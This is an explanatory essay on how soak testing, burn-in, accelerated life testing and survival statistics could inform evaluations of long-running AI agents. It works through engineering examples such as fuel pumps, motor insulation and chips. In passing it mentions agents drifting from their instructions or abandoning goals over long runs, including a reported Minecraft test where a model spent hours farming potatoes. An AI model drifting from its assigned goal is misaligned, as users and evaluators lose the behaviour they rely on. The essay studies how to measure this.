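# Soak testing, burn-in and accelerated life testing as precedents for evaluating long-running AI agents

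## Lifetimes, failure rates and the problem of testing long AI runs

Reliability engineering is the study of how long equipment works before it fails. Much of it relies on life testing, in which engineers run a sample of units, record when and how they fail, and use statistics to predict how the whole population will behave in service. The practice grew with consumer electronics, aerospace and power systems after the Second World War, according to *Life testing*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE. As products came to last longer, waiting for them to fail became impractical, so engineers looked for faster methods. Soak testing, burn-in and accelerated life testing all use a limited period of running to draw conclusions about long service.

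A product's service life can be much longer than the time available to test it. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a communications satellite whose builders may have only eight months to test components that must work for 10 or 15 years. Few of those components would fail in eight months under normal conditions, so the engineers would have almost no failure data to analyse.

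People who evaluate AI agents face a related problem. An AI agent is a language model, together with the software around it, that works through many steps by calling tools and reading the results. Some agents now run for a long time. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a 2026 project in which dozens of agents, built on the company's Claude model, worked largely autonomously for 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of the theorem. By contrast, every test episode in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) ended at 20 steps. An agent that behaves well for 20 steps may still drift later in a run, meaning that its behaviour moves away from its instructions or its earlier conduct.

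The contrast is less stark than those two figures suggest. Most agent use is short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works for a median of about 45 seconds before it stops. Long turns are rare but getting longer. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. These figures are for single turns, and a whole run can last much longer because a user can reply and send the agent back to work with its history intact. Some evaluations have also become long. *Transect* (2026), a paper on tools for inspecting evaluation records, mentions runs that produce millions and sometimes billions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports on a 141-hour test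 in the game Minecraft. A 20-step episode could hardly have caught the lapse described in the title.

The problem lies with the long runs, which are a small share of use and expensive to reproduce. *Emergence World* (2026), which presents a simulated world for groups of agents, argues that short benchmarks remain necessary but cannot serve as acceptance tests where behaviour over several days decides whether a deployment is safe. Standard reporting practice adds to the problem. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that it centres on the mean success rate, the percentage of tasks an agent completes. That rate doesn't show when in a run the failures happened, which is the information reliability engineers work with.

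### Survival, hazard and censoring

For units of the same design, the survival function S(t) is the probability that a unit has not failed by exposure t. Exposure is the amount of operation, such as hours for a pump or miles for a car. The hazard rate h(t) is the rate of failure at exposure t among the units that are still working. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency, compares it to a speedometer reading, which can change from one instant to the next. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026), a study of hard disks, gives a sense of scale. If 1,000 drives of the same age have a yearly hazard of 0.02, roughly 20 of them will fail in the next twelve months, provided the hazard stays about level.

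Either function determines the other. Adding up the hazard from 0 to t gives the cumulative hazard H(t), and then S(t) = exp(-H(t)).

Engineers often fit the Weibull family of curves, S(t) = exp(-(t/s)^k). The scale s stretches the curve along the time axis, and about 63% of units have failed by t = s, whatever the value of k. The exponent k, called the Weibull shape, determines how the hazard, h(t) = (k/s)(t/s)^(k-1), changes with age. The hazard falls as units age if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1, as in wear-out. If k equals 1, the hazard is constant, so an old unit that still works is exactly as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one.

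NIST gives the example of a car's fuel pump whose lifetime follows a Weibull distribution with shape 1.5 and scale 8,000 hours of use. A typical owner runs the pump for 800 hours a year, or 4,000 hours in five years. The fraction of pumps still working after five years is exp(-(4,000/8,000)^1.5), or about 0.702, so roughly 30% fail within that time.

Now suppose the maker tests these pumps for only 800 hours, one year's worth of use, and about 3.1% fail. The five-year forecast depends on the shape, which the maker does not know. A constant hazard would imply about 15% failures by year five, and a shape of 0.5 would imply about 7%. The true answer is 30%. All three curves pass through the same point at 800 hours, but by 4,000 hours the highest is about four times the lowest. A team that runs an agent for an hour to predict its failure rate over a week has the same problem, with a much larger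 ratio between the two durations.

The timing of the failures within the first year would help to tell the curves apart, but only about three pumps in a test of 100 would fail. The test ends before the others fail, so the engineer knows only that each of their lifetimes exceeds 800 hours. Statisticians call this censoring. Leaving out the survivors would badly underestimate the mean lifetime, because the failed pumps necessarily average less than 800 hours, while the mean for the whole population is about 7,200. The standard remedy is to use what the engineer knows about every pump. A failed pump contributes the probability density at its failure time, and a survivor contributes S(800), the probability of lasting at least 800 hours.

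This removes the bias but cannot supply information that the test never produced. The precision of an estimate depends mainly on the number of failures. According to NIST, a test in which 5 out of 10 units fail is more informative than one in which 2 out of 1,000 do. An engineer could instead run the test until a set number of units have failed, but managers seldom agree to this because nobody can tell them in advance when the test will end.

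Censoring also applies directly to agents. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, the event is an agent's first "claim", which ends its episode. An agent that reaches step 20 without making one is censored at that step. The paper also reports a restricted mean survival time, the area under the survival curve up to the 20-step cap, which summarizes those steps but doesn't estimate survival beyond them.

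Two further conventions need care when applied to agents. Hazard rates, as NIST defines them, apply only to first failures in a population of units that are not repaired. Agents often repair their own mistakes, for example by restoring a file they wrongly deleted. An evaluator can treat the first unrecovered error as the end of the run and report a hazard rate, or count every error in a continuing run and report a rate of occurrence, but the two rates measure different things. Engineers also analyse each failure mode separately, and treat a unit that fails in some other way as censored at that moment. For an evaluator who studies abandoned goals, a run that ends because a server crashed at step 300 shows only that the agent had kept its goal for 300 steps. This method assumes that the two kinds of failure are independent, which is doubtful for agents because a confused agent may well crash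 the server itself.

### What each method is for

Soak testing means running a system for a long time at ordinary load to reveal faults that build up, such as a program never releasing the memory it takes. A short test would miss these faults no matter how many times it was repeated.

Burn-in means running every unit for a period before delivery, so that the weak ones fail in the factory and the maker can remove them. It helps only where the failure rate falls with age, as in the early part of the "bathtub curve" that describes many products.

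Accelerated life testing raises a stress, such as temperature or voltage, above its normal level so that units fail sooner. Quantitative accelerated life testing is meant to show how long units will last in normal use. For this, engineers need an acceleration factor, the number by which they multiply a lifetime in the test to get the lifetime in normal use.

Soak testing, burn-in and accelerated life testing all involve leaving equipment switched on and waiting, but success in one settles little about the others. A month-long soak test of a single server can expose a leak without giving a usable estimate of the failure rate across a thousand servers. Burn-in improves the batch that the maker ships, but a unit that passes it may still wear out early. An accelerated test can give a good estimate of a design's median lifetime without showing which unit will fail next week.

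### What changes when the weights do not

A pump ages because its material changes: metal fatigues and seals harden. Nothing comparable happens inside a language model during ordinary use. Its weights, the numbers that training set, are the same at the millionth step as at the first. Given the same input and the same settings, the model has the same probabilities of producing each output, however long it has been in service. (The company that runs it may replace it with a newer model, but that is a change of part, and it falls outside drift as defined above.)

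Anything that changes over a run must therefore be outside the model's weights. The most immediate candidate is the context, the text the model can read when it produces its next output, including its own earlier outputs. Stored notes and memory files, the tools, and the agent's environment can also change. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) describe changes in memory with the equation M(t+1) = U(M(t), H(t); θ). The function U produces the memory after a session from the memory before it, M(t), and the session's dialogue, H(t), while θ stands for the settings of the memory system, including the model that maintains it. Even with θ fixed, the memory changes at every session, and errors in it can carry forward. In their tests, over 50 to 200 sessions, accuracy on questions about earlier sessions tended to fall, at a rate that varied between memory systems. This is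 good evidence that an agent can get worse while its weights stay fixed, but it concerns the recall of facts, and an agent that forgets a budget figure has not necessarily departed from its instructions.

*Neither Layer Alone* (2026) adds the surrounding system to the list, namely the software that carries records from one session to the next and a set of tools that changes while the agent's goals stay active. In early attempts at the Fermat project, for example, the agents made some progress and then lost track of the project's state. The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved them to a platform that kept a map of the theorem statements outside any one agent's memory. There was no controlled comparison, so it is uncertain how much the platform helped, but the move changed how the work was recorded without changing the model's weights.

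When an agent's weights are fixed, an evaluator can save its context and memory on the fifth day of a run and load them into fresh copies of the same model, recreating the day-five agent as many times as needed. Clearing the context and memory restores the new agent. Engineers testing physical equipment lack this advantage, since they cannot transfer five years of wear from an old pump to a new one. The agent's environment is harder to save and restore, especially when it includes live websites or files that other people are editing.

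The disadvantage is that extrapolation is harder to justify. Escobar and Meeker say that engineers justify predictions from accelerated tests either by physical or chemical theory of the failure process or by long experience with similar units. No established theory relates a longer context or a more cluttered memory to how fast an agent drifts, and agents change too quickly for long experience to build up. Making an agent's task harder therefore does not by itself show that an hour of the hard task is equivalent to a day of the ordinary one.

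### What counts as time for an agent

For the fuel pump, exposure was hours of use. Calendar age would have mixed taxis with ordinary cars, which use their pumps less. A taxi that runs its pump for 1,600 hours a year reaches 8,000 hours in five years, by which point 63% of such pumps have failed, compared with 30% of the pumps in ordinary cars of the same age.

Agents offer more scales to choose from. Even clock time, which seems the obvious one, is hard to measure. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent. On a day in June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had agents running for a total of 2.5 hours, and the figure at the 99th percentile was about 71 hours. The total can exceed 24 hours because it adds together agents that ran in parallel. It also excludes any gap of more than 30 minutes. Three agents that each run for a day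 produce about the same total as one agent that runs for three days, but only the single agent has three days of history.

Steps and tokens follow the agent's own activity more closely, but adding them up across agents creates the same problem. The Fermat project used about six billion output tokens, but dozens of agents shared the work, so the total is a poor measure of how far any single agent had moved from its starting instructions.

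A fourth scale is the time a person would need for the task. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that, by May 2026, 25.6% of sampled individual Codex users had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. A language model estimated the hours, and OpenAI calls the estimates directional. The evaluation group METR uses the same scale in the best-known measurements of agent ability, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, treats it as the time axis of a survival curve. The scale measures how much work a task contains, and Anthropic warns against reading it as running time. METR's figure of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 refers to the human's hours, and the agent's own could be far fewer.

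Measuring an agent's lifetime in steps instead of hours can change the Weibull shape, and therefore whether the agent appears to become less reliable as it runs, whereas changing from hours to minutes alters only the scale. Suppose that an agent has a constant hazard λ per step, so that its survival function after n steps is S(n) = exp(-λn). Suppose also that each step takes longer than the one before because the context keeps growing, and that the elapsed time is t = cn², with c constant. Then n = (t/c)^0.5, and the survival function in clock time is exp(-λ(t/c)^0.5), a Weibull curve with shape 0.5. An analyst who measures these runs in hours will find that the hazard falls over time and might conclude that the agent becomes more reliable with experience, even though its hazard per step is constant.

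Failure rates per hour and per token can both be calculated correctly, but which is more useful depends on what causes the failures. A login that expires after 12 hours will expire even if the agent is idle, whereas a context fills up only as tokens are added, however quickly or slowly that happens. An agent that waits overnight for a long computation adds perhaps ten hours of clock time and almost no text, so a failure rate per hour from such runs will look low and will mislead anyone who applies it to an agent that works without a pause.

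## How accelerated life testing turns a short test into a lifetime estimate

To run an accelerated life test, engineers choose a stressor, meaning the condition they will raise, and test groups of units at several levels of it. They fit a lifetime distribution at each level, fit a law that links lifetime to stress, and extrapolate that law down to normal use. (Running a part more often, instead of under more stress, is a different way to save time.)

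### The procedure, in a test of motor insulation

*An Overview of Accelerated Life Testing* (Liley, 2015) analyses a test of electric motor insulation rated for temperatures up to 130 °C. When the insulation deteriorates, the motor short-circuits.

The stressor was temperature, because heat makes insulation deteriorate faster. A different failure mechanism would call for a different stressor. For example, engineers often raise humidity to speed up corrosion, but Escobar and Meeker point out that testing a product that fails by drying out would require lower humidity.

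The engineers tested ten specimens at each of four temperatures: 150, 170, 190 and 220 °C. Testing at only one raised temperature would not have shown how the insulation's lifetime changes with temperature. Liley advises setting the lowest level as close to normal use as possible and putting a large share of the units there, which keeps the extrapolation short. However, few of those units fail during the test. All ten specimens at 150 °C were still working after 8,064 hours, about 11 months, while five of the ten at 220 °C failed within 504 hours.

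Liley then fitted a lognormal distribution to the lifetimes at each temperature. In this distribution, the logarithms of the lifetimes follow a bell curve with centre μ, which determines the median lifetime, and spread σ. A fitted curve is necessary because 23 of the 40 lifetimes are censored.

Fitting the law replaces the separate curves with a single model whose centre moves along a line as temperature changes and whose spread stays the same. This model has fewer free parameters, so it cannot fit better than the separate curves. Liley found that it fitted almost as well, and a standard statistical test did not reject it. That is weak support, since with only 17 failures the test could easily miss a moderate departure from the line.

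Extending the line down to 130 °C gives a median lifetime of about 34,000 hours, or nearly four years, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18,000 to 64,000 hours. Liley warns that such intervals leave out uncertainty about the model. This one accounts for the small number of specimens, but it is valid only if the same line continues below 150 °C, where nobody saw a specimen fail.

### What an acceleration factor assumes

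The usual way to connect lifetimes in a test with lifetimes in normal use is the scale-accelerated model:

T(test) = T(use) / AF

Here T is a unit's lifetime and AF is the acceleration factor. The same factor applies to the whole distribution of lifetimes. If AF is 10, the time by which 1% of units fail is a tenth as long in the test as in normal use, and so are the median and the time by which 99% fail.

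Suppose that some stress makes the fuel pump from the previous section age 10 times as fast. The Weibull scale falls from 8,000 hours to 800 and the shape stays at 1.5, so 30% of the pumps fail within 400 hours instead of 4,000. The engineers see in 17 days of continuous running the failures that would take five years of typical use.

Taking logarithms gives log T(test) = log T(use) − log AF. On a log scale, then, stress slides the distribution to the left without changing its width or form. Engineers can check this part of the model. If the lifetimes are Weibull, the shape should be the same at every stress level, and if they are lognormal, σ should be. When higher stress changes the spread, no single factor converts test time into service time, because early failures and late ones need different factors. (Equal spreads at the test levels do not prove that the model still holds at normal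 stress.)

Scale acceleration differs from proportional hazards, in which stress multiplies the hazard rate. Proportional hazards is written as h_test(t) = Ψ × h_use(t), where Ψ is a constant for a given level of stress. Suppose a unit cannot fail in its first 1,000 hours, because a seal takes that long to wear through, and has a constant hazard rate afterwards. Doubling the hazard rate makes failures more frequent after 1,000 hours but doesn't shorten the failure-free period, because the hazard rate during that period is zero. A scale acceleration of two shortens the failure-free period to 500 hours.

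For Weibull lifetimes the two models agree, with Ψ = AF^k, where k is the Weibull shape. A tenfold acceleration of the fuel pump multiplies its hazard at every age by 10^1.5, or about 32. Escobar and Meeker note that the models agree for no other distribution. This is because scale acceleration turns the cumulative hazard H(t) into H(AF × t), while proportional hazards turn it into Ψ × H(t). The two can be equal at every age and for every acceleration factor only if H(t) is a power of t, which makes the distribution Weibull.

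A harder task might double an AI agent's chance of error at every step. That would be a proportional-hazards effect, and an evaluator would collect failures faster. But if the failures of interest happen around step 1,000 because mistakes have accumulated in the agent's notes, doubling the chance of error at each step would not necessarily make the notes at step 100 resemble those at step 1,000. To do that, the harder task would have to make mistakes accumulate in the notes faster.

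### Temperature and the Arrhenius law

Heat is among the most common stressors, and engineers have a law for it. Svante Arrhenius found in the late 1800s that the rate of a simple chemical reaction depends on temperature as follows:

rate = γ × exp(−E / (k_B × T))

Here T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15) and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. E is the activation energy, the minimum energy the reaction needs, in electronvolts (eV), and γ is another constant of the material.

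Suppose that a unit fails once the reaction has gone a certain distance. Its lifetime is then inversely proportional to the rate, and the acceleration factor is the rate in the test divided by the rate in use. The constant γ cancels, which leaves

AF = exp[11,605 × E × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

where 11,605 is 1/k_B in kelvins per electronvolt. Apart from the two temperatures, which the engineers know, the factor depends only on E.

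Escobar and Meeker apply this formula to an electronic power element held together with adhesive. The element is meant for use at 50 °C, and the planned test is at 120 °C. Past experience with the product suggests an activation energy between 0.4 and 0.6 eV. In kelvin the temperatures are 323.15 and 393.15, so 11,605 × (1/T_use − 1/T_test) is 6.39. The factor is exp(0.4 × 6.39), or about 13, for an activation energy of 0.4 eV, about 25 for 0.5 eV, and about 46 for 0.6 eV.

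If the median lifetime in the test were 2,000 hours, the median in use would be about 3 years at the low end of that range and between 10 and 11 years at the high end. An uncertainty of 0.1 eV either way therefore changes the estimate more than threefold. Testing a thousand more units at 120 °C would not reduce this uncertainty, because it would only measure the 2,000 hours more precisely. The engineers need to know E more precisely, either from the chemistry of the reaction or from tests at other temperatures. Under the Arrhenius law, the logarithm of lifetime plotted against 1/T is a straight line, and its slope gives E.

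Manufacturers often assume an activation energy instead of measuring it. *Details of Reliability Calculations*, a page from the chip maker Analog Devices, assumes 0.7 eV and obtains a factor of 77 between a test at 125 °C and use at 55 °C. A thousand hours in the oven then count as 77,000 hours of service, or almost nine years. The factor would be about 42 at 0.6 eV and about 145 at 0.8 eV. The company also multiplies the number of chips by the hours of testing and by the factor to get a total of "equivalent device hours". This treats 100 chips tested for 10 hours as equal to 10 chips tested for 100 hours, which is correct only if the hazard is constant. The 10-hour test would miss a fault that takes 50 hours to develop, while the 100-hour test would reveal it.

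The Arrhenius law is an approximation for most products. A real failure may involve several reactions, each with its own activation energy, and the formula works if one slow step controls the speed of the process. Escobar and Meeker call this a strong assumption that is usually impossible to verify completely. A later theory by the chemist Henry Eyring adds another term that depends on temperature. In Escobar and Meeker's example of a device used at 90 °C and tested at 160 °C, with an activation energy of 1.2 eV, the extra term raises the acceleration factor from 491 to 586. That 19% difference is small compared with the effect of not knowing the activation energy, since another 0.1 eV would raise the same factor by about 68%.

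Still, the Arrhenius law has a long track record. Escobar and Meeker quote the statistician Wayne Nelson as saying that in some applications, such as motor insulation, engineers suspect their data rather than the law when the two disagree.

### Device-A

A test of an electronic component called Device-A shows how much of a final estimate can come from the model. The test lasted 5,000 hours, about seven months, but was meant to determine whether the device would meet a failure-rate target through 10,000 and 30,000 hours at its normal operating temperature of 10 °C. JMP's *Example of an Arrhenius Accelerated Failure Lognormal Model* (2026), a guide to the company's statistics software, goes through the analysis in the usual order: plot lifetime against temperature, fit a lognormal distribution to each temperature group separately, fit one model to all the groups, and calculate survival at 10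 °C for the two durations.

The table below sets the test results beside the values from an Arrhenius-lognormal model fitted to all four groups.

| Temperature | Units tested | Failures seen | Failures expected under the fitted model | Median lifetime under the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 30 | 0 | 0.002 | 212,000 hours |
| 40 °C | 100 | 10 | 9.5 | 18,000 hours |
| 60 °C | 20 | 9 | 10.9 | 4,500 hours |
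| 80 °C | 15 | 14 | 13.8 | 1,300 hours |

Under the model, about 0.1% of devices at 10 °C fail by 10,000 hours and 2.3% by 30,000 hours. The 95% interval for the 30,000-hour estimate is roughly 0.3% to 14%.

The model fits the data well at the three higher temperatures. It also agrees with the 10 °C data, but so would almost any optimistic model. Even if the true fraction failing were fifty times what the model implies, the most likely result among 30 devices would still be no failures. The 10 °C results alone are compatible with as many as 9.5% of devices failing within 5,000 hours. Testing that group could have revealed a gross defect that appears only in the cold, but it could not confirm an estimate of 0.1%.

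Nearly all the information about service at 10 °C therefore comes from 33 failures at 40 °C and above, extrapolated using the Arrhenius law. ReliaSoft's *Arrhenius-Lognormal Model*, a software maker's worked example that includes the individual failure times, gives a 95% interval for the activation energy of 0.47 to 0.79 eV. Across that range, the acceleration factor between 10 °C and 80 °C goes from about 46 to about 610. The factor is uncertain by more than ten to one even though the engineers measured the activation energy on the device itself, at several temperatures.

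### Voltage and temperature cycles

For voltage and pressure, engineers commonly use a different law, the inverse power law, AF = (V_test / V_use)^n, where V is the stress and n is an exponent estimated from data. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of generator insulation designed for 120 volts per millimetre. The engineers wanted to know when the first 1% and 5% of specimens would fail at that stress. They tested 15 specimens at each of five levels from 170 to 220 volts per millimetre, and even at 170 none failed in 6,480 hours. The estimated exponent was 9, which means that raising the stress from 120 to 170 shortens life by a factor of about 23. An exponent of 7 would make that factor about 11, and an exponent of 11 would make it about 46.

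Escobar and Meeker say that engineers generally regard this law as empirical and use it because it has often described their data well. It can also be derived from a simple physical model. Insulation loses strength with age and breaks down when its strength falls below the voltage across it. If strength declines as a power of age, lifetime is a power of voltage.

Repeated heating and cooling damages equipment differently from steady heat, because materials expand and contract and eventually crack. The Coffin-Manson law gives the number of cycles to failure as N = δ / (ΔT)^b, where ΔT is the size of the temperature swing and δ and b depend on the material and the test. The exponent b is about 2 for some metals and about 5 for the plastic that encloses computer chips. Doubling the swing therefore cuts the number of cycles to failure by a factor of about 4 for those metals and about 32 for the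 plastic. Swings below some threshold may do almost no damage, in which case the formula would predict failures that never happen.

A product made of both materials has no single acceleration factor, even under a single stressor. *Reliability Growth* (2015), a US National Research Council report on the reliability of defence systems, says for a similar reason that accelerated life tests are most useful where one failure mode predominates and depends on one type of stress. Engineers therefore usually test components this way and seldom whole systems. The report also classes accelerated life testing as a technique for hardware only, which fits the laws above, since each describes a process in a material. An agent looks more like a whole system than a component because it can fail through its notes, its tools or its reading of the instructions. There is no reason to expect one stressor to speed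 up all these kinds of failure equally.

Evaluators can check a forecast much sooner than the generator engineers can. Insulation may have to last for decades, while an agent's full run takes days or weeks. An evaluator who proposed an empirical law for agents could complete some ordinary runs at full length and compare them with the forecast, although a new model might well need a new comparison.

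### Measuring decline before failure

A life test records only when each unit failed, or that it did not. Engineers can learn much more from the surviving units if they can measure how far each has deteriorated. In a degradation test, they repeatedly measure a quantity such as a lamp's brightness or a spring's stiffness, and estimate when it will cross the threshold they count as failure. The test can end before any unit reaches that threshold.

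LED lighting depends on accelerated life testing. According to *Gamma Process Degradation Modeling and Performance-Driven Opportunistic Maintenance Optimization for LED Lighting* (2026), typical LED packages last more than 60,000 hours, almost seven years of continuous light, so failures in service are scarce. Makers routinely run a standard degradation test, LM-80, before they release a product. The paper uses the Arrhenius law to relate how fast LEDs degrade to temperature, assuming that the failure mechanism is the same at every stress level.

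Meeker, Escobar and Lu (1999), in *Accelerated Degradation Tests*, work through the case of an integrated circuit called Device-B, whose power output falls with age. The designers wanted to know what proportion would fail within 15 years, or about 130,000 hours, at 80 °C. They counted a device as failed once its output had dropped by 0.5 decibels, which is a loss of about 11%. The test covered 34 devices at 150, 195 and 237 °C, and the analysis described each device's drop in power by a curve:

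D(t) = D_max × [1 − exp(−R × AF × t)]

D_max is the drop the device would eventually reach, R is the speed of the reaction at 80 °C, and AF is the Arrhenius factor for the test temperature. D_max and R vary from device to device, but the activation energy is the same for all. Because AF multiplies t, a device at a higher temperature follows the same curve faster, as in the scale-accelerated model. An estimate of how D_max and R vary then gives the fraction of devices that will cross the threshold by any given time.

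None of the seven devices at 150 °C crossed the threshold in 4,000 hours. They would have added little information to an ordinary life test, and its estimate for 80 °C would have been based on failures at 195 °C and above. The degradation analysis could use their gradual loss of power. With the fitted activation energy of 0.667 eV, 4,000 hours at 150 °C are equivalent to about 150,000 hours at 80 °C, which covers the full 15 years.

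An estimated 14% of devices would fail within 15 years, with a 90% interval from 0.5% to 64%. Meeker and colleagues attributed the width to the small number of units at 150 °C and the long extrapolation to 80 °C. An interval that wide would be of little use to a designer deciding how many spare circuits to include. The readings were simulated from a model based on limited real data, because the original measurements were proprietary. The example therefore illustrates the method without confirming the forecast for the real device.

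Degradation testing also needs a quantity that leads to the failure being studied. For a lamp that dims, the brightness that counts as failure is set by convention, and Meeker and colleagues call crossing that threshold a "soft failure". When a resistor drifts until its circuit stops working, that is a hard failure. The level at which this happens can differ between units, so the analysis has to model the threshold as well as the drift. The National Research Council adds that some systems fail suddenly without any earlier decline.

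This approach is attractive for agents because a run that ends without a failure could still show how close the agent came to one. Evaluators can already measure some quantities repeatedly, such as recall accuracy, which Zhu, Ro and colleagues tracked across sessions. To use recall as a degradation measure for abandoned goals, evaluators would have to show that agents with worse recall later abandon their goals more often, and at roughly what level of recall this begins. An agent might also stop following instructions that it still recalls perfectly, in which case the recall measurements would show no decline before the failure.

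## Why accelerated testing needs a known failure mechanism

An accelerated life test uses failures at high stress to forecast lifetime at normal stress. In Liley's test of motor insulation, no specimen failed below 170 °C, so the forecast for 130 °C depended on a law relating lifetime to temperature across the 40 degrees in between.

The test cannot show that the law holds at normal stress. If enough units failed near that stress to check the law, the engineers could estimate the lifetime from those failures and would hardly need the law. Escobar and Meeker say that even at the stresses where units do fail, the data usually have little power to reveal any but the most serious errors in the model.

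Support for the law therefore has to come from outside the test, either from knowledge of the failure mechanism or from long experience. If a single chemical reaction controls how insulation ages at both 170 °C and 130 °C, the chemistry gives a reason to expect the same law at both temperatures. Engineers who tested similar insulation decades ago, and have since seen how long it lasted in motors, can compare their test results with its life in use. Engineers with neither source are guessing how life changes with temperature. They may have no other way to get an answer in time, but R. A. Evans argued in 1977 that being "the only game in town" does not make a test valid, and Escobar and Meeker agree.

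### Why a good fit is not enough

*Reliability Data Analysis Experiences* (Meeker, 2016) describes a fatigue test of 108 metal springs. Engineers repeatedly compressed each spring by 50, 60 or 70 thousandths of an inch until it failed or reached 5 million cycles. They needed to forecast failures at a gentler compression of 20 thousandths.

Escobar and Meeker compare two laws for these data. A power law, in which halving the compression always multiplies lifetime by the same factor, predicts that 10% of the springs will fail by 900 million cycles. An exponential law, in which each thousandth of an inch less compression multiplies lifetime by the same factor, puts that point at 84 million cycles. The power law fitted the data better, but the data could not rule out the exponential law. The engineers preferred the power law because they had experience of the same failure mode in similar materials.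 The choice between forecasts that differed more than tenfold therefore depended heavily on knowledge from outside the test.

Escobar and Meeker say it would take "extremely large amounts of data" to distinguish the Arrhenius law from Eyring's version by data alone, because a small change in the estimated activation energy compensates for most of the difference between them.

Adding terms until the curve follows the data more closely doesn't help either. Escobar and Meeker warn that an empirical model can fit the data excellently and still give nonsense when extrapolated, and they cite quadratic models as an example. Every quadratic curve has a turning point. If it lies below the tested range, the model implies that reducing stress below that point shortens life.

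When engineers don't know a law relating stress to lifetime for a new failure mechanism, the most direct approach is to run life tests at many stress levels and work out its form from the results. According to HBK's *accelerated testing data analysis without a known physical failure model*, this takes so many tests that it can be very slow and expensive. The results also support the law only over the range of stresses at which units failed.

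### When two mechanisms compete

Most products can fail in more than one way, and higher stress seldom speeds up every mechanism equally. Take an invented chip that can fail by corrosion, with an activation energy of 0.3 eV, or by the growth of gold-aluminium compounds where its wires are attached, with an activation energy of 1.0 eV. Both values are among the published ones that Pecht (1993), in *The Influence of Temperature on Microelectronic Device Failure Mechanisms*, lists for these mechanisms. Suppose that each mechanism has a constant failure rate at any given temperature, and that the chip normally runs at 50 °C. The Arrhenius law then gives these rates, in failures per million hours:

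| Temperature | Corrosion | Wire joints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 °C (normal use) | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| 120 °C (test) | 68 | 598 | 666 |
| 150 °C (test) | 128 | 4,850 | 4,978 |

Corrosion causes 91% of failures in normal use but less than 3% at 150 °C. An engineer who counts the failures in the two tests without separating them by cause will calculate an activation energy of 0.96 eV and forecast 1.4 failures per million hours at 50 °C. The true rate is nearly eight times as high, so the chips have a mean lifetime of about 10 years instead of the roughly 80 that the forecast implies.

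A third test temperature would barely help. At 135 °C the total failure rate is only 1.3% below the line through the other two points, and the engineer would need thousands of failures to notice the gap. Opening the failed chips to see what went wrong would be far more useful, because the engineer could then extrapolate each mechanism with its own activation energy. But only about three of 30 failures at 120 °C would come from corrosion, so the corrosion estimate, which matters most, would be the least precise.

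Two reactions can also damage the same part. Escobar and Meeker write the total damage after time t as

D(t) = D₁ × [1 − exp(−R₁ × AF₁ × t)] + D₂ × [1 − exp(−R₂ × AF₂ × t)]

where each reaction has its own final damage D, its own rate R in normal use and its own acceleration factor AF. Unless AF₁ and AF₂ are equal at every temperature, multiplying t by a single number cannot turn the damage curve for normal use into the curve for the test. The scale-accelerated model then fails even though each reaction obeys the Arrhenius law perfectly.

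Engineers commonly gave a whole electronic device one activation energy, and the US military's handbook for predicting electronic reliability had built the Arrhenius law into its models. Pecht, writing for the US Army, objected to this standard practice because the acceleration factors of individual failure mechanisms ranged from 6.5 to 503.

Some failure mechanisms do not speed up with heat. Fast-moving "hot" electrons can damage a transistor, and they do slightly more harm when it is cold, so this mechanism has an activation energy of about −0.06 eV. Under the usual assumption of 0.7 eV, 1,000 hours of testing at 125 °C counts as 77,000 hours at 55 °C, as in the Analog Devices calculation. If hot electrons caused the failure, the same test would count as only about 690 hours at 55 °C. Pecht adds that a designer who trusts the 0.7 eV figure may cool the system to make it last longer and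 shorten its life instead.

Pecht also says that a change of 0.1 eV in activation energy can alter the predicted lifetime tenfold. That is right for an extrapolation from −55 to 125 °C, but between 50 and 120 °C the same change alters the lifetime by a factor of only about 1.9. His main criticism, of using one activation energy for many mechanisms, is stronger. It doesn't apply to using the Arrhenius law for a single reaction that engineers understand.

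A harsher test can miss a fault. In *Wrong Method*, Porter describes valves that failed at one temperature but worked well at higher and lower ones. They would all have passed a test in an oven set well above that temperature.

### Failures that only high stress causes

High stress can also cause failures that would never happen in normal use. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of insulation for high-performance electromagnets at five voltage stresses, from 100.3 to 361.4 kilovolts per millimetre, compared with a design value of 50. When lifetime was plotted against stress on logarithmic scales, the results at the four lower levels fell roughly on a straight line, but at 361.4 the specimens failed in a new way. Insulation engineers thought heat had probably built up inside the material, an effect that was not important at the lower voltages.

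Meeker warns that the extra failures make the forecast too optimistic. Early failures at the highest stress pull that end of the line down and make the whole line steeper, so it gives a longer lifetime when extended to low stress. The analysts therefore left the 361.4 group out.

The same thing happened in a study of LEDs, where engineers raised both temperature and current. They tested 50 LEDs at each of six combinations and counted an LED as failed once its light fell to 60% of its starting level. None dimmed that far during the test, so the analysts extended each LED's dimming curve to estimate when it would. The harshest combination, 130 °C and 40 milliamps, introduced a new failure mode. Escobar and Meeker report that when the engineers first included data from that combination, they got physically impossible estimates of LED life at the normal 20 °C and 20 milliamps.

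Analysts working with related data made a mistake that is easy to repeat. They added an interaction term, which lets the effect of temperature depend on the current, to better fit the results at high temperature and current. The fitted model then predicted shorter lives in normal use than in the test.

Suppose 10 degrees of extra heat cuts lifetime by 59% at 40 milliamps and by 26% at 30 milliamps. In natural logarithms, these changes are −0.9 and −0.3. Extending the trend in a straight line gives +0.3 at 20 milliamps, which means the same extra heat would lengthen life by 35%. A failure mode that appears only when temperature and current are both high can produce this pattern, because it makes heat look especially damaging at high current. Meeker shows a corrected analysis that omits both the harshest test group and the interaction term, which lets the effect of heat vary with current.

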